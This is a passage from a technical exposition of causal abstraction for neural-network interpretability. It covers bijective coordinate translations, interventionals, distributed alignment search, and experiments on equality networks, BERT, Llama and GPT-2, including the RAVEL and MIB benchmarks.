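Suppose we fix some of the new coordinates. Let Set be the operation that overwrites those coordinates with the chosen values and leaves the others alone. In τ(L), this is a hard intervention, and it changes the mechanisms from F\*(w) to Set(F\*(w)). We want new mechanisms G for the original network that have the same effect, which means that for every state v,

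τ(G(v)) = Set(F\*(τ(v))).

By the definition of F\*, F\*(τ(v)) is the same as τ(F(v)). Substituting this and applying τ⁻¹ to both sides gives

G(v) = τ⁻¹(Set(τ(F(v)))).

The intervention on the network first computes what the old mechanisms would have produced. It then translates the result into the new coordinates, overwrites the chosen coordinates and translates back. This operation is an interventional because G depends on F.

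Theorem 30 in Geiger and colleagues' paper states that every bijective translation is an exact transformation, if we match each hard intervention on the new variables with the interventional just derived. To prove it, suppose v is a solution of the network after the interventional. Then each of the following lines is equivalent to the next:

- v = τ⁻¹(Set(τ(F(v))))
- τ(v) = Set(τ(F(v)))
- τ(v) = Set(F\*(τ(v)))

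The last line means that τ(v) is a solution of the translated model after the hard intervention. The argument also holds in reverse, and every state of the new model is the translation of some state of the old one. So τ maps the solutions of the old model to exactly the solutions of the new one, as exact transformation requires.

The interventionals must also form an intervention algebra. If we perform one that overwrites coordinates with Set₁ and then one that does so with Set₂, the combined mechanisms are

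τ⁻¹(Set₂(τ(τ⁻¹(Set₁(τ(F(v))))))) = τ⁻¹(Set₂(Set₁(τ(F(v))))).

The inner τ and τ⁻¹ cancel, so the interventionals combine just as the overwriting operations do and obey the same two laws.

Rubenstein and colleagues explain in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) that an exact transformation lets us treat the new variables as causes in their own right, not merely as quantities calculated from the real causes. In their example, we can say that raising the temperature of a gas increases its pressure without working through what happens to each particle. That example discards detail, but the same reasoning applies when a transformation keeps all the detail.

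### Patching the AND network after rotating it back

For the AND network, let τ leave the inputs and the output alone and rotate the two neurons back by 20 degrees. The new coordinates are

- P = 0.940A₁ − 0.342A₂
- Q = 0.342A₁ + 0.940A₂

Applying the formula for F\* gives a much simpler model, in which P is X₁, Q is X₂, and O is 1 if P + Q = 2 and 0 otherwise.

We can now repeat the experiment that failed. The base (0, 1) gives P = 0 and Q = 1, and the source (1, 0) gives P = 1 and Q = 0. Taking P from the source and keeping Q from the base makes both 1. Translating back gives A₁ = 1.282 and A₂ = 0.598, so the weighted sum is 2 and the output is 1, as required. Geiger and colleagues use the term "distributed interchange intervention" for an interchange intervention in translated coordinates.

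We can also write the intervention directly in terms of the neurons. It changes both neurons but only one variable, P. To set P to a value p, we add 0.940(p − P) to A₁ and subtract 0.342(p − P) from A₂, where A₁, A₂ and P are the values that the old mechanisms give. On the base (0, 1), P is 0, so setting it to 1 adds 0.940 to the first neuron and subtracts 0.342 from the second. On the base (0, 0), the same rule gives 0.940 and −0.342, and the output is correctly 0.

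The rule works for every combination of base and source. It has the same form as the digit interventional, which adds the difference between the new digit and the old one, multiplied by the digit's place value.

This network is easy to redescribe because its designers chose the rotation angle, so we know how to undo the rotation. We don't have that information for a trained network, so an experimenter has to find suitable coordinates. Bijective translation only defines how to intervene once we have them.

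### Modular features and the question of linearity

Interpretability researchers often talk about "features" inside a network without saying exactly what counts as one. Geiger and colleagues propose defining modular features as any set of variables that forms an intervention algebra and that we can reach by a bijective translation. Individual neurons qualify, since a translation may leave every variable unchanged. Perpendicular directions in a layer's activation space, such as P and Q, also qualify, as do larger parts of a model, such as attention heads.

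The definition does not require the translation to be linear. Rotations will be enough if the linear representation hypothesis is right, but Geiger and colleagues do not build that hypothesis into the theory because it might rule out meaningful structure.

The digit example already needs a non-linear translation, because the number 472 holds three variables on a single axis and no rotation of one axis can separate them. Some trained networks appear to do something similar. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks to read a sequence of up to nine symbols and then repeat it. These networks read one symbol at a time and keep their entire memory in a single vector.

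Csordás and colleagues first tested whether the vector has a separate linear subspace for the symbol at each position. They learned how to rotate the vector and assign the rotated dimensions to positions. They then swapped the dimensions for some positions between two sequences and checked whether the network repeated the correct mixture. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols.

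Neither worked in the smallest networks, so they tried an "onion" representation, in which every position has its own order of magnitude. To replace a symbol, they subtracted the old symbol's learned vector from the new symbol's, scaled the result for the position, and added it to the network's vector. This is close to the rule for changing a digit. The table gives the average accuracy of each intervention for networks with vectors of different lengths.

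| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one symbol | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear, pairs of symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Networks of the two smallest sizes repeat whole sequences correctly at least 95% of the time, so they must store the symbols somehow, and only the onion intervention changes those symbols reliably. The search for linear subspaces might have failed only because the search method works badly on small networks. To check this, Csordás and colleagues ran it on equally small networks that did not receive their own previous outputs while repeating the sequence, and it succeeded.

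The results for the largest networks are harder to interpret because linear interventions work perfectly, but the onion intervention also works 94% of the time. Success with one set of variables therefore does not rule out another.

These are small networks on an artificial task. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues write that they know of no pretrained large language model in which a non-linear representation realizes a causal variable. Researchers have linearly read out the state of the board from a model trained on the game Othello, which had earlier seemed to represent it non-linearly. The main reason to leave linearity out of the definition is therefore to avoid assuming in advance that these representations must be linear.

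### Every bijection gives an exact description

The proof of Theorem 30 assumes nothing about τ except that it has an inverse. The theorem holds even if τ is nonlinear or complicated, and even if the new variables have nothing to do with the network's own computation. For the AND network, it holds whether we rotate the neurons back by 20 degrees, rotate them by 50 degrees or leave them as they are. The theorem guarantees that the translated model is faithful to the network, but not that one of the model's coordinates is the first bit.

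The definition of modular features is just as permissive. The hard interventions on the new variables always form an intervention algebra, so every bijective translation supplies a set of modular features. We therefore learn very little about the AND network from the fact that P and Q are modular features. They stand out because they match the algorithm's two variables, so exchanging one of them has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

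Even such a match can be unconvincing if we choose the translation to produce it. In the same paper, Geiger and colleagues give an example for the hierarchical equality task, using a circuit with two intermediate variables. D₁ is True if the first pair is equal, and D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs. The output Z copies D₂, so D₁ has no effect on the answer.

We can translate D₁ and D₂ into Y₁ and Y₂ by setting Y₁ equal to D₁ and making Y₂ True exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. The map is one-to-one, since we can recover D₂ from Y₁ and Y₂. On an ordinary run, Y₂ is True exactly when the second pair is equal. The translated model is the obvious algorithm for the task, and Y₁ does affect its answer.

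To fix Y₁ at True in the original circuit, we fix D₁ at True and make D₂ compute whether the second pair is equal. Only the change to D₂ affects the answer. This intervention must be an interventional for the two laws to hold. Suppose we have already fixed Y₂ at True. If we then installed "the second pair is equal" as the mechanism of D₂, we would undo that intervention. The interventional starts from the mechanism that the first intervention produced, and it correctly makes D₂ True on every input.

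Geiger and colleagues acknowledge a strong intuition that this circuit does not really implement the algorithm. They are still inclined to accept a minimal notion of implementation that allows such cases, and to treat whether an implementation explains anything as a separate question. Their definition depends on which translations are permitted, such as only linear maps or all bijections. Sutter and colleagues proved that the definition excludes very little if all bijections are permitted.

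An unrestricted translation can also change what it means to intervene on a variable that it seems to leave alone. In the earlier model, X is 0 unless we intervene, and Y is True if X is greater than 5. We can keep X but replace Y with W, which is True when Y doesn't match whether X is greater than 5. This translation is also one-to-one. Without interventions, X is 0 and both Y and W are False.

Fixing X at 7 makes Y True in the original model but False in the translated model. In the translated model, F\* compares Y with the value that X's old mechanism computes, which is still 0, so the formula makes W True and Y is False. Theorem 30 still holds because it matches "fix X at 7" in the new model with an interventional that also changes Y's mechanism. Translations that leave the inputs unchanged and mix only neurons within one layer, like the rotation of the AND network, avoid this problem.

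Philosophers of causation had reached a similar conclusion about variables before the work on neural networks. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) starts from Peter Spirtes's result that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, which suggests that no set is the correct one. Eberhardt extends the result to linear models in general, then examines whether preferring simpler systems, or variables we can intervene on, would help us choose.

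One way to be more selective is to require more than exactness. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start with a constructive abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own block of low-level variables. They ask which translations keep it constructive. Any bijection keeps the abstraction exact if we also translate the interventions, but it may not keep the variables in separate blocks.

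In their simplest example, the low-level variables are two bits, X₁ and X₂, each in its own block. The translation replaces X₁ with a bit V₁ that is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ, and keeps X₂ as V₂. Fixing X₁ at 0 then means copying V₂ into V₁, which is not a hard intervention because the value written depends on V₂. Recovering X₁ also requires both new variables, so X₁ and X₂ no longer have separate blocks.

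Zaghw and colleagues prove that one class of translations preserves every constructive abstraction built on a given set of blocks. These translations make any invertible change of coordinates within each block and may then move the coordinates to new positions, as long as we keep track of which block each coordinate belongs to. Any other translation breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may preserve others. For example, suppose four bits are split into two blocks of two, and each high-level variable records whether the bits in its block differ. Flipping both bits of the first block whenever the third bit is 1 mixes the blocks, but it preserves this abstraction because it doesn't change whether the first two bits differ.

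The theorem explains why the rotation made a difference in the AND network. If each neuron is its own block, the rotation mixes the blocks, so it can create or destroy a constructive abstraction. If both neurons form a single block, the rotation stays inside it and changes nothing at the block level, so an abstraction that treats the pair of bits as one variable with four values works equally well before and after.

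The same theorem suggests how to carry an intervention from one network to another that stores the same variables in different coordinates. Zaghw and colleagues tested this on autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a short code and reconstruct the input from it. They used synthetic data with two groups of underlying factors, and each code had two blocks. They trained a reference network and ten others, and kept the four of the ten that reconstructed the data accurately. They then edited a block of the reference code and translated the edit into each of the other four codes with a map fitted block by block. The translated edits had nearly the intended effect, with a normalized squared error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstruction without any edit. However, the networks' design matched the way the data were generated, and the experimenters used the true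 values of the factors to identify which block held which variable.

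## Variables spread over shared neurons

A bijective translation gives a network new coordinates, but it does not say which coordinates stand for which variable of an algorithm. A distributed alignment does both, in two steps:

1. An alignment map, which is a bijective translation applied layer by layer, gives the activations new coordinates.
2. An ordinary alignment then divides up the new coordinates, instead of the neurons, among the algorithm's variables.

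An algorithm is a distributed abstraction of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network after a change of coordinates. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain that the change of coordinates has to come first because constructive abstraction is defined only for hard interventions, and an intervention on part of a neuron's value becomes a hard intervention only in the new coordinates.

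In the rotated AND network, the new coordinates are P and Q, and each bit has one of them as its cell. The first neuron holds 0.940P + 0.342Q, so it contributes to both variables, and each variable draws on both neurons. Variables can therefore share neurons freely, but each new coordinate belongs to at most one variable. A layer of n neurons still has n coordinates after a rotation, so it can represent at most n variables.

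A change of coordinates separates the variables in one earlier example but not in another. An object's kinetic and potential energy could not have separate cells when the low-level variables were velocity, height and mass. But if the mass is positive and the velocity is never negative, we can describe the object by its kinetic energy, potential energy and mass instead. Each energy then has its own coordinate, and the mass is unassigned. To set the kinetic energy alone, we change the velocity by an amount that depends on the mass. In the grid example, no choice of coordinates lets us set the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half independently, because no grid has an entirely black upper half and an entirely white left half.

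### Swapping one block of coordinates

To test a distributed alignment, we perform an interchange intervention in the new coordinates. Call the coordinates in a variable's cell its block. With one variable and one source, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on the source and record the activation vector s at the chosen layer.
2. Run the network on the base up to the same layer, which gives the activation vector b.
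3. Apply the alignment map to both vectors.
4. Overwrite the variable's block in the base with the values from the source, and leave the other coordinates alone.
5. Apply the inverse of the alignment map to get a new activation vector, h.
6. Put h in place of b and let the base run continue.

We then compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the matching swap.

If the alignment map is a rotation, steps 3 to 5 reduce to one line. The new axes are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Let R be the matrix whose columns are the axes of the variable's block. Then Rᵀb lists the block's coordinates in the base, and RRᵀb is the part of b that lies along those axes. Removing that part and adding the corresponding part of s gives

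h = b − RRᵀb + RRᵀs = b + RRᵀ(s − b).

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula in this form. The formula does not include the axes outside the block, so we don't have to compute them. For the variable P in the AND network, R is the single column (0.940, −0.342), and the formula gives the same rule as before for changing the two neurons.

With several variables, each can come from its own source. If variable j has the axes Rⱼ and the source vector sⱼ, then

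h = b + R₁R₁ᵀ(s₁ − b) + R₂R₂ᵀ(s₂ − b) + …,

with one term for each variable that we replace. The terms do not interfere with one another because the blocks are perpendicular. Whatever lies outside the replaced blocks still comes from the base.

For example, an intervention on the AND network can use (0, 0) as the base and take P from the source (1, 0) and Q from the source (0, 1). The base contributes nothing, P contributes (0.940, −0.342) and Q contributes (0.342, 0.940). The neurons therefore hold (1.282, 0.598), as they do on the input (1, 1), and the output is 1. The network outputs 0 on the base and on both sources when run normally, so it must have combined the two bits after the swap.

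### Learning the rotation

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 to find suitable axes in a trained network by gradient descent. Before the search starts, the experimenter has to choose:

- the algorithm, and how its inputs and outputs correspond to those of the network;
- the place to intervene, which is a layer and, in a language model, usually a token position as well;
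- the number of coordinates in each variable's block.

The network's weights stay fixed during the search, and only the rotation changes. For each training example, the experimenter draws a base and one or more sources, then performs the interchange intervention on the algorithm to find the answer that the network should give. The loss is

the sum, over all training examples, of −log(the probability that the network gives the algorithm's answer after the distributed interchange intervention).

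Each step of gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make those answers more probable. A software constraint keeps the axes perpendicular and of length 1. A full rotation matrix for a site with 512 neurons has about 262,000 entries, but a two-dimensional block needs only 1,024 because the formula uses only the block's own axes.

The loss specifies what the output should be after a swap, but not which activations correspond to which values of the intermediate variables, such as True. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues recover this value map afterwards by running the network and the algorithm on the same input and mapping the values in the network's block to the value of the algorithm's variable. The map is undefined for block values that no input produces.

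This construction fails, and the abstraction does not hold, if two inputs produce exactly the same block values but different values of the variable. Because activations are real numbers, two different inputs in a finite set will seldom agree exactly, so a value map will usually exist even if the activations for True and False are mixed with no simple boundary. The evidence for an alignment therefore comes from the swaps rather than from the existence of the map.

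Restricting the search to rotations also excludes some usable linear codes. Suppose two neurons hold p + q and q. Changing p without changing q means moving the activations along the first neuron's axis. But the coordinate along that axis is p + q, so a swap brings over q too. If p and q are both 0 in the base, and p is 0 and q is 1 in the source, the swap leaves the neurons at 1 and 0. The network now holds p = 1, although p was 0 in both runs. No rotation avoids this problem, but a linear map that uses the first neuron minus the second as one coordinate and the second neuron as the other does.

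Geiger and colleagues (2023) note that DAS could use any invertible map that gradient descent can train, including a non-linear one, but they use rotations because other maps are harder to find. Later variants automate some of the experimenter's other choices. Boundless DAS learns the size of each block along with the rotation, and HyperDAS trains a second network to choose the token positions and construct the axes.

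### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues' first test used the hierarchical equality task. They trained small feed-forward ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons, using random vectors to represent the objects. The networks reached 100% test accuracy, including on vectors that were not in the training data.

Geiger and colleagues then searched for three sets of variables: both comparisons, the left comparison alone, and a copy of the first object. In the search for both comparisons, the score covers examples that replaced one comparison's value using one source and examples that replaced both values using two sources. The two possible answers were equally common, so chance was about 50%.

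They compared DAS with two alignments that use whole neurons. One came from searching over windows of neighbouring neurons, and the other from replacing each axis of the learned rotation with a nearby neuron's axis. The table gives the best IIA for the first hidden layer.

| Variables | DAS | Best window of neurons | Neurons nearest the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 100% | 60% | 73% |
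| Left comparison | 99% | 64% | 60% |
| Copy of the first object | 52% | 50% | 46% |

The scores in the bottom row are low because DAS could not find the copy of the first object. They matter as much as the high scores because they show that DAS did not succeed with every algorithm that solves the task.

The perfect score for both comparisons came from a layer of 16 neurons with two blocks of eight coordinates, which filled the layer. In a layer of 32 neurons, two blocks of four reached 97%, even though the other 24 coordinates still came from the base. Scores for both comparisons did not exceed 67% in the second layer or 53% in the third, perhaps because the network had already combined the comparisons by then.

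The measured gap between DAS and the neuron-level methods is probably somewhat too large. The DAS scores are the best of three training runs, measured on the same examples used to train the rotation, while neither neuron-level method involved its own training. The window search also missed better sets of neurons, since the alignment nearest the rotation beat it by 13 points. The search tried only 32 of the roughly 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32.

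A low DAS score is not conclusive either, because gradient descent can miss a good rotation. In the 16-neuron network, the search for both comparisons reached 100% with blocks of eight. Its training examples included swaps of the left comparison alone, so one of its blocks should have worked almost perfectly for that comparison. Yet a separate search for the left comparison, also with a block of eight, reached only 90%.

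The second test used BERT, a pretrained language model, which Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence entails another. The two sentences differ in one word. For example, "someone is in a taxi" entails "someone is in a car", because a taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so not playing sitars does not entail not playing instruments. The proposed algorithm has two Boolean variables, one for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails its counterpart in the second, and one for whether the sentences contain a negation.

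BERT bases its final answer on the vector at a single token position, which has 768 numbers in each layer. In the ninth layer, DAS found two blocks of 256 coordinates with an IIA of 100% for both variables. The best neuron-level alignment reached 51%.

Geiger and colleagues then froze the first rotation and searched for a smaller block within the one for word entailment. Half of its coordinates were enough to transfer the identity of one of the words, with an IIA of 98%. They concluded that BERT stores the identities of the two words at this point rather than the entailment relation between them. In the equality network, a search inside the block for the left comparison reached an IIA of only 51% for the identity of the first object. A perfect IIA for a variable therefore shows that the block contains enough information to determine the variable, but not that the network has already computed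 it.

### Separating facts about the same entity

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared rotations with neurons more fairly by training both on the same kind of examples. They used Llama2-7B, a language model with 32 layers and an activation vector of 4,096 numbers at each token position. Their benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. For example, a city's attributes are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

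Suppose a prompt asks the model which continent Paris is in. An experimenter replaces the block for "continent" in the vector at the end of the city's name with the corresponding block from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". If the prompt instead asks what language people in Paris speak, the model should still answer "French" after the same swap.

This second check is necessary because each prompt asks about only one attribute. Copying Tokyo's whole vector could also produce "Asia", and we couldn't tell from the answer that the language had changed too. Huang and colleagues give every method two scores for each attribute. The Cause score is how often the swap changes the attribute to the source's value, and the Iso score is how often the other attributes keep their old values. The final score is the average of the two, so a method that always transfers everything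 gets about 50% at best.

Ordinary DAS trains only for the Cause score. Huang and colleagues added a version that trains for both, with the loss

Cause loss + the average Iso loss over the other attributes.

They did the same for a method that learns which neurons to copy. The table gives each method's final scores at its best layer, on entities and prompts that were not in the training data.

| Method | Trained to keep other attributes fixed | New entities | New prompts |
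|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole vector | no | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | no | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Learned set of neurons | no | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | no | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Learned set of neurons | yes | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | yes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

With the same training signal, rotation is better than choosing neurons by 6.4 points on new entities and 11.7 points on new prompts. The advantage is much smaller than in the 2023 experiments, but it is better evidence that shared neurons are the reason for it, because both methods could learn from the correct counterfactual answers. The best version of DAS scored highly with a block of about 4% of the coordinates.

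The sparse autoencoder represents each vector as a combination of 16,384 features, of which only a few should be active at once. It learns these features without attribute labels, and a classifier then selects the ones that predict each attribute. The autoencoder reconstructs each vector imperfectly, so it is not a bijective translation, and some of its errors may come from information lost in reconstruction.

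Even the best scores are far from 100%. Huang and colleagues found some attributes that no supervised method they tried could separate. Changing a city's country tended to change its language, and changing its latitude tended to change its longitude, but the methods could separate language from continent. The training objective also made a large difference. A block that ordinary DAS had found for the continent changed the time zone in 62% of cases, while training for both scores removed most such effects.

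These failures might reflect how the model stores the facts, or they might come from searching for linear subspaces at a single token position. The attributes were also easier to separate later in the network. For a city's country, the Iso score of the best version of DAS rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to more models and tasks. The tasks include simple arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice question, and sentences in which a model must work out who received something. The models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama-3.1 8B. In the part of the benchmark about causal variables, researchers submit a location in the model and a way of re-expressing its activation vector. The benchmark then changes the proposed variable in the new coordinates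 and checks whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Researchers cannot see the final test set, which for some tasks includes words absent from the training data.

DAS did best among the methods Mueller and colleagues tested. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons, a weaker result for autoencoders than RAVEL's comparison with copying whole vectors. *MIB* takes the difference between methods as a sign of real progress in the field. Later that year, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reported substantial further improvements from methods with non-linear components. But higher scores from more flexible maps are harder to interpret, because a sufficiently flexible map can fit almost any algorithm.

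### Testing variables one at a time

A distributed alignment uses one alignment map to give each of an algorithm's variables a separate block. Much of the later work tests a weaker condition by learning each variable's subspace in a separate search. Huang and colleagues do this for each attribute in RAVEL. The procedure doesn't require the subspaces for two attributes to be perpendicular, so they might not form a single alignment.

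Overlap between subspaces matters when we want to replace two variables at once. Suppose separate searches place the first variable along the first neuron's axis and the second along the diagonal between two neurons. Start with a base of (0, 0), and take the first variable from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 0). If we replace the second variable first, we end with (1, 0). If we replace it last, we end with (0.5, −0.5), and the first variable no longer has the value we gave it. This breaks the law that interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order.

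Pîslar and colleagues also align each variable separately. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, and searched each of its 12 layers for seven possible variables: the three numbers, the three sums of two numbers, and the total. Each block had 256 coordinates, drawn from the activations at all token positions.

DAS could find each of the three numbers with high accuracy up to the fourth layer, but only the total by the eleventh. In between, several variables worked part of the time, and the most accurate apart from the total were Z and X + Y. X + Y probably did better than the other partial sums because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can combine X and Y before it reaches Z.

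The total had an IIA of 100% at every layer, including the early ones, where the model had not yet added anything. A block can pass this test just by carrying all three numbers, because replacing all of them also replaces their sum. The algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the total is always accurate but explains nothing about how the model adds, so Pîslar and colleagues call it trivial.

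To account for the partial successes, they let different inputs follow different algorithms. Their procedure assigns each input either to an algorithm such as "add X and Y first" or to the trivial one. It assigns as many inputs as possible to an algorithm while keeping that algorithm's IIA among those inputs above a chosen threshold. The strength of a combined hypothesis is the share of inputs assigned to nontrivial algorithms.

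The method was also tried on a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluates one of 64 possible logical expressions, such as "not (not X and Y)". With a threshold of 100%, one combination of two algorithms covered 88% of the inputs, while each algorithm alone covered less than 50%. The procedure selected those inputs because swaps between them succeeded, so the perfect accuracy is partly a result of the selection. It also produces a list of inputs rather than a rule, so it doesn't explain why the model would treat those inputs differently from the others.

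Feucht and colleagues applied DAS to a case where it was unclear how the model reached its answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary addition problems and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month comes six months after August. Other researchers had found that language models represent months and weekdays in a circle. A model could therefore answer by moving around the circle, without computing a number above 12.

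For each kind of question, Feucht and colleagues searched for three variables at the last token position: the starting concept (August), the offset (six) and the answer (February). They trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested on 512 others, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. The table gives the test IIA at layer 18. The values for the starting concept and offset come from just before the layer's feed-forward part, and those for the answer come from just after it.

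| Task | Starting concept | Offset | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Feucht and colleagues trained and tested each variable separately, but here a single swap tests more than it does in RAVEL. If the base prompt is about two months after April and the source prompt is about six months after October, replacing the starting concept should give December, two months after October. The answer is right only if the swap brings in October from the source and leaves the base's offset of two unchanged. Single swaps do not test whether the model still answers correctly when the concept and the offset come from two different sources.

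Copying the whole vector at this position cannot isolate the starting concept, because the offset is already there when the concept arrives. The offset reaches the last token around layer 15, and for weekdays, copying the whole vector at that layer transferred the offset alone 81% of the time. Once both are present, only a subspace can separate them. In ordinary addition, even subspaces of up to 16 dimensions separated the two numbers poorly, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model has already begun to fuse them.

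The subspaces also helped show which algorithm the model uses. When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to output 14, the sum of 6 and 8, and sometimes 114. Over 60% of such swaps gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100. The model therefore appears to add first and then convert 14 into February, instead of moving around a circle of twelve months.

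These results depend on a much more flexible search than choosing neurons. An eight-dimensional block in Llama-3.1-8B has 32,768 adjustable numbers, which Feucht and colleagues fitted to 3,584 pairs. The block also works on test pairs made from new combinations of prompts, but this does not show that the model relies on the same subspace when nobody intervenes. Linear searches can find subspaces that the model does not normally use.

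Feucht and colleagues also have evidence for the answer subspace from setting neurons to zero. They picked out the 28 neurons (about 0.2%) in the feed-forward part of layer 18 whose output weights overlap most with the answer subspace for addition. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that part of the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%.

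## Which variables a shared component carries

To change one variable alone, we have to find the block that holds it and specify what stays fixed. What stays fixed depends on how we describe the rest of the component. Two descriptions can define the variable in the same way and preserve all the information in the component, yet give different results when we change the variable.

### Two ways to split six values

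Suppose a component can hold any whole number from 0 to 5. One variable it might carry is the remainder on division by 3. To recover the number we need a second variable, and either the parity (the remainder on division by 2) or the quotient (how many times 3 goes into the number) will do.

| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder by 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
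| Quotient by 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every combination of remainder and parity occurs exactly once, and so does every combination of remainder and quotient. Both descriptions are therefore bijective translations. We call the first the parity split and the second the quotient split.

If we start from 4, which has remainder 1, and change only the remainder to 2, the result must be 2 or 5, the only numbers with remainder 2. It is 2 under the parity split, which keeps the number even, and 5 under the quotient split, which keeps the quotient at 1.

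We can't use the two laws for interventionals to choose a split, because each split satisfies them. The laws fail only if we mix the splits. For example, if we start from 4 and set the remainder to 2 under the parity split, we get 2, and then setting the quotient to 1 gives 5. In the opposite order, setting the quotient to 1 leaves 4 unchanged, and then setting the remainder to 2 gives 2.

There are two further splits. The second variable only has to separate 0 from 3, 1 from 4 and 2 from 5, since the numbers in each pair have the same remainder. This allows eight ways of assigning 0 and 1, or four if we ignore which value we call 0. Each has the form

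(quotient + g(remainder)) mod 2,

where g assigns 0 or 1 to each remainder. For parity, g is 1 when the remainder is 1, and 0 otherwise.

How the network uses the number can narrow the choice. Suppose later computation uses only the parity, so our algorithm predicts that replacing the remainder won't change the output. Going from 4 to 2 doesn't change the output, but going from 4 to 5 does, so only the parity split passes. If later computation uses only the quotient, only the quotient split passes. If it uses only the remainder after division by 3, then 2 and 5 have the same effect, so both splits pass and no test based on the output can distinguish them.

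If the network outputs the whole number, both splits also pass, but with different algorithms. One computes the output as 3 × quotient + remainder, and the other as (3 × parity + 4 × remainder) mod 6. After we set the remainder to 2, the first predicts 5 and the second predicts 2. Each prediction is correct for the intervention defined by its own split, so an experiment tests an algorithm and a split together.

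Earlier computation can also help identify which variables a shared component carries. If one input sets the parity and another sets the remainder, the quotient depends on both inputs, so an algorithm with a separate variable for each input matches only the parity split. But IIA compares only outputs. If later computation used only the remainder, IIA would not detect the difference, and we would also have to compare the intermediate values.

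*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* turns this kind of evidence into a formal assumption that each high-level variable has "anchors". These are low-level variables that either influence only that high-level variable or are influenced only by it. Other low-level variables may be shared. If the low-level model also has a suitably simple pattern of dependencies, the high-level variables are unique up to simple changes in how we express their values. In our example, a later neuron that depended only on the parity would be an anchor of the second kind.

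### Reading and writing directions

The same choice arises with linear patches. To move one number from a source vector s to a base vector b, we need a reading direction r, which extracts the number, and a writing direction w, along which we change the base:

h = b + w(r·s − r·b), where r·w = 1.

The condition r·w = 1 ensures that h has the same reading as the source.

Let the base be (0, 0), the source (1, 0) and the reading direction (1, 0), so the variable is the value of the first neuron. Writing along (1, 0) gives (1, 0), which keeps the second neuron fixed. Writing along (1, 1) gives (1, 1), which keeps the difference between the neurons fixed. Both set the first neuron to 1, as required. If later computation uses the second neuron, (1, 0) is the better writing direction, and if it uses the difference, (1, 1) is better. If it uses only the first neuron, the two directions work equally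 well.

For a layer of n neurons, r·w = 1 is one equation in n unknowns, so the reading direction leaves n − 1 numbers free. In Llama2-7B, that is 4,095 numbers for a one-dimensional variable.

In a complete linear change of coordinates, the reading directions determine the writing directions. If the rows of a matrix M are the reading directions of all the coordinates, the columns of M⁻¹ are their writing directions. Because MM⁻¹ is the identity matrix, each writing direction has dot product 1 with its own reading direction and 0 with every other. A variable's writing direction therefore depends on how we read all the other coordinates, including those not assigned to any variable.

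If M is a rotation, its inverse is its transpose, so we read and write each coordinate along the same direction. This is why the DAS formula uses R for both. But using a rotation is a convention, and it may not suit the network. In the earlier example, where two neurons hold p + q and q, we have to read p along (1, −1) but write it along (1, 0).

Geiger and colleagues use the same convention to turn a linear probe into a bijective translation. A probe is a model trained to predict a concept from activations, so it supplies only reading directions. They complete it with perpendicular axes, which also gives the concept writing directions, but the probe's training didn't test the effect of writing along them.

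Whether two directions are perpendicular also depends on the scale of each neuron. In a ReLU network, we can double a neuron's activation and halve its outgoing weights without changing what the network computes. Suppose a variable is the sum of two neurons that are both 0, and we want to set it to 2. A rotation moves them equally, to (1, 1). If we double the scale of the second neuron, the variable becomes the first neuron plus half the second, so the reading direction is (1, 0.5), and the rotation sets the neurons to (1.6, 0.8). On the old scale this is (1.6, 0.4). The sum is still 2, but the same convention gives a different intervention on an equivalent network.

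### Coordinate changes inside and across blocks

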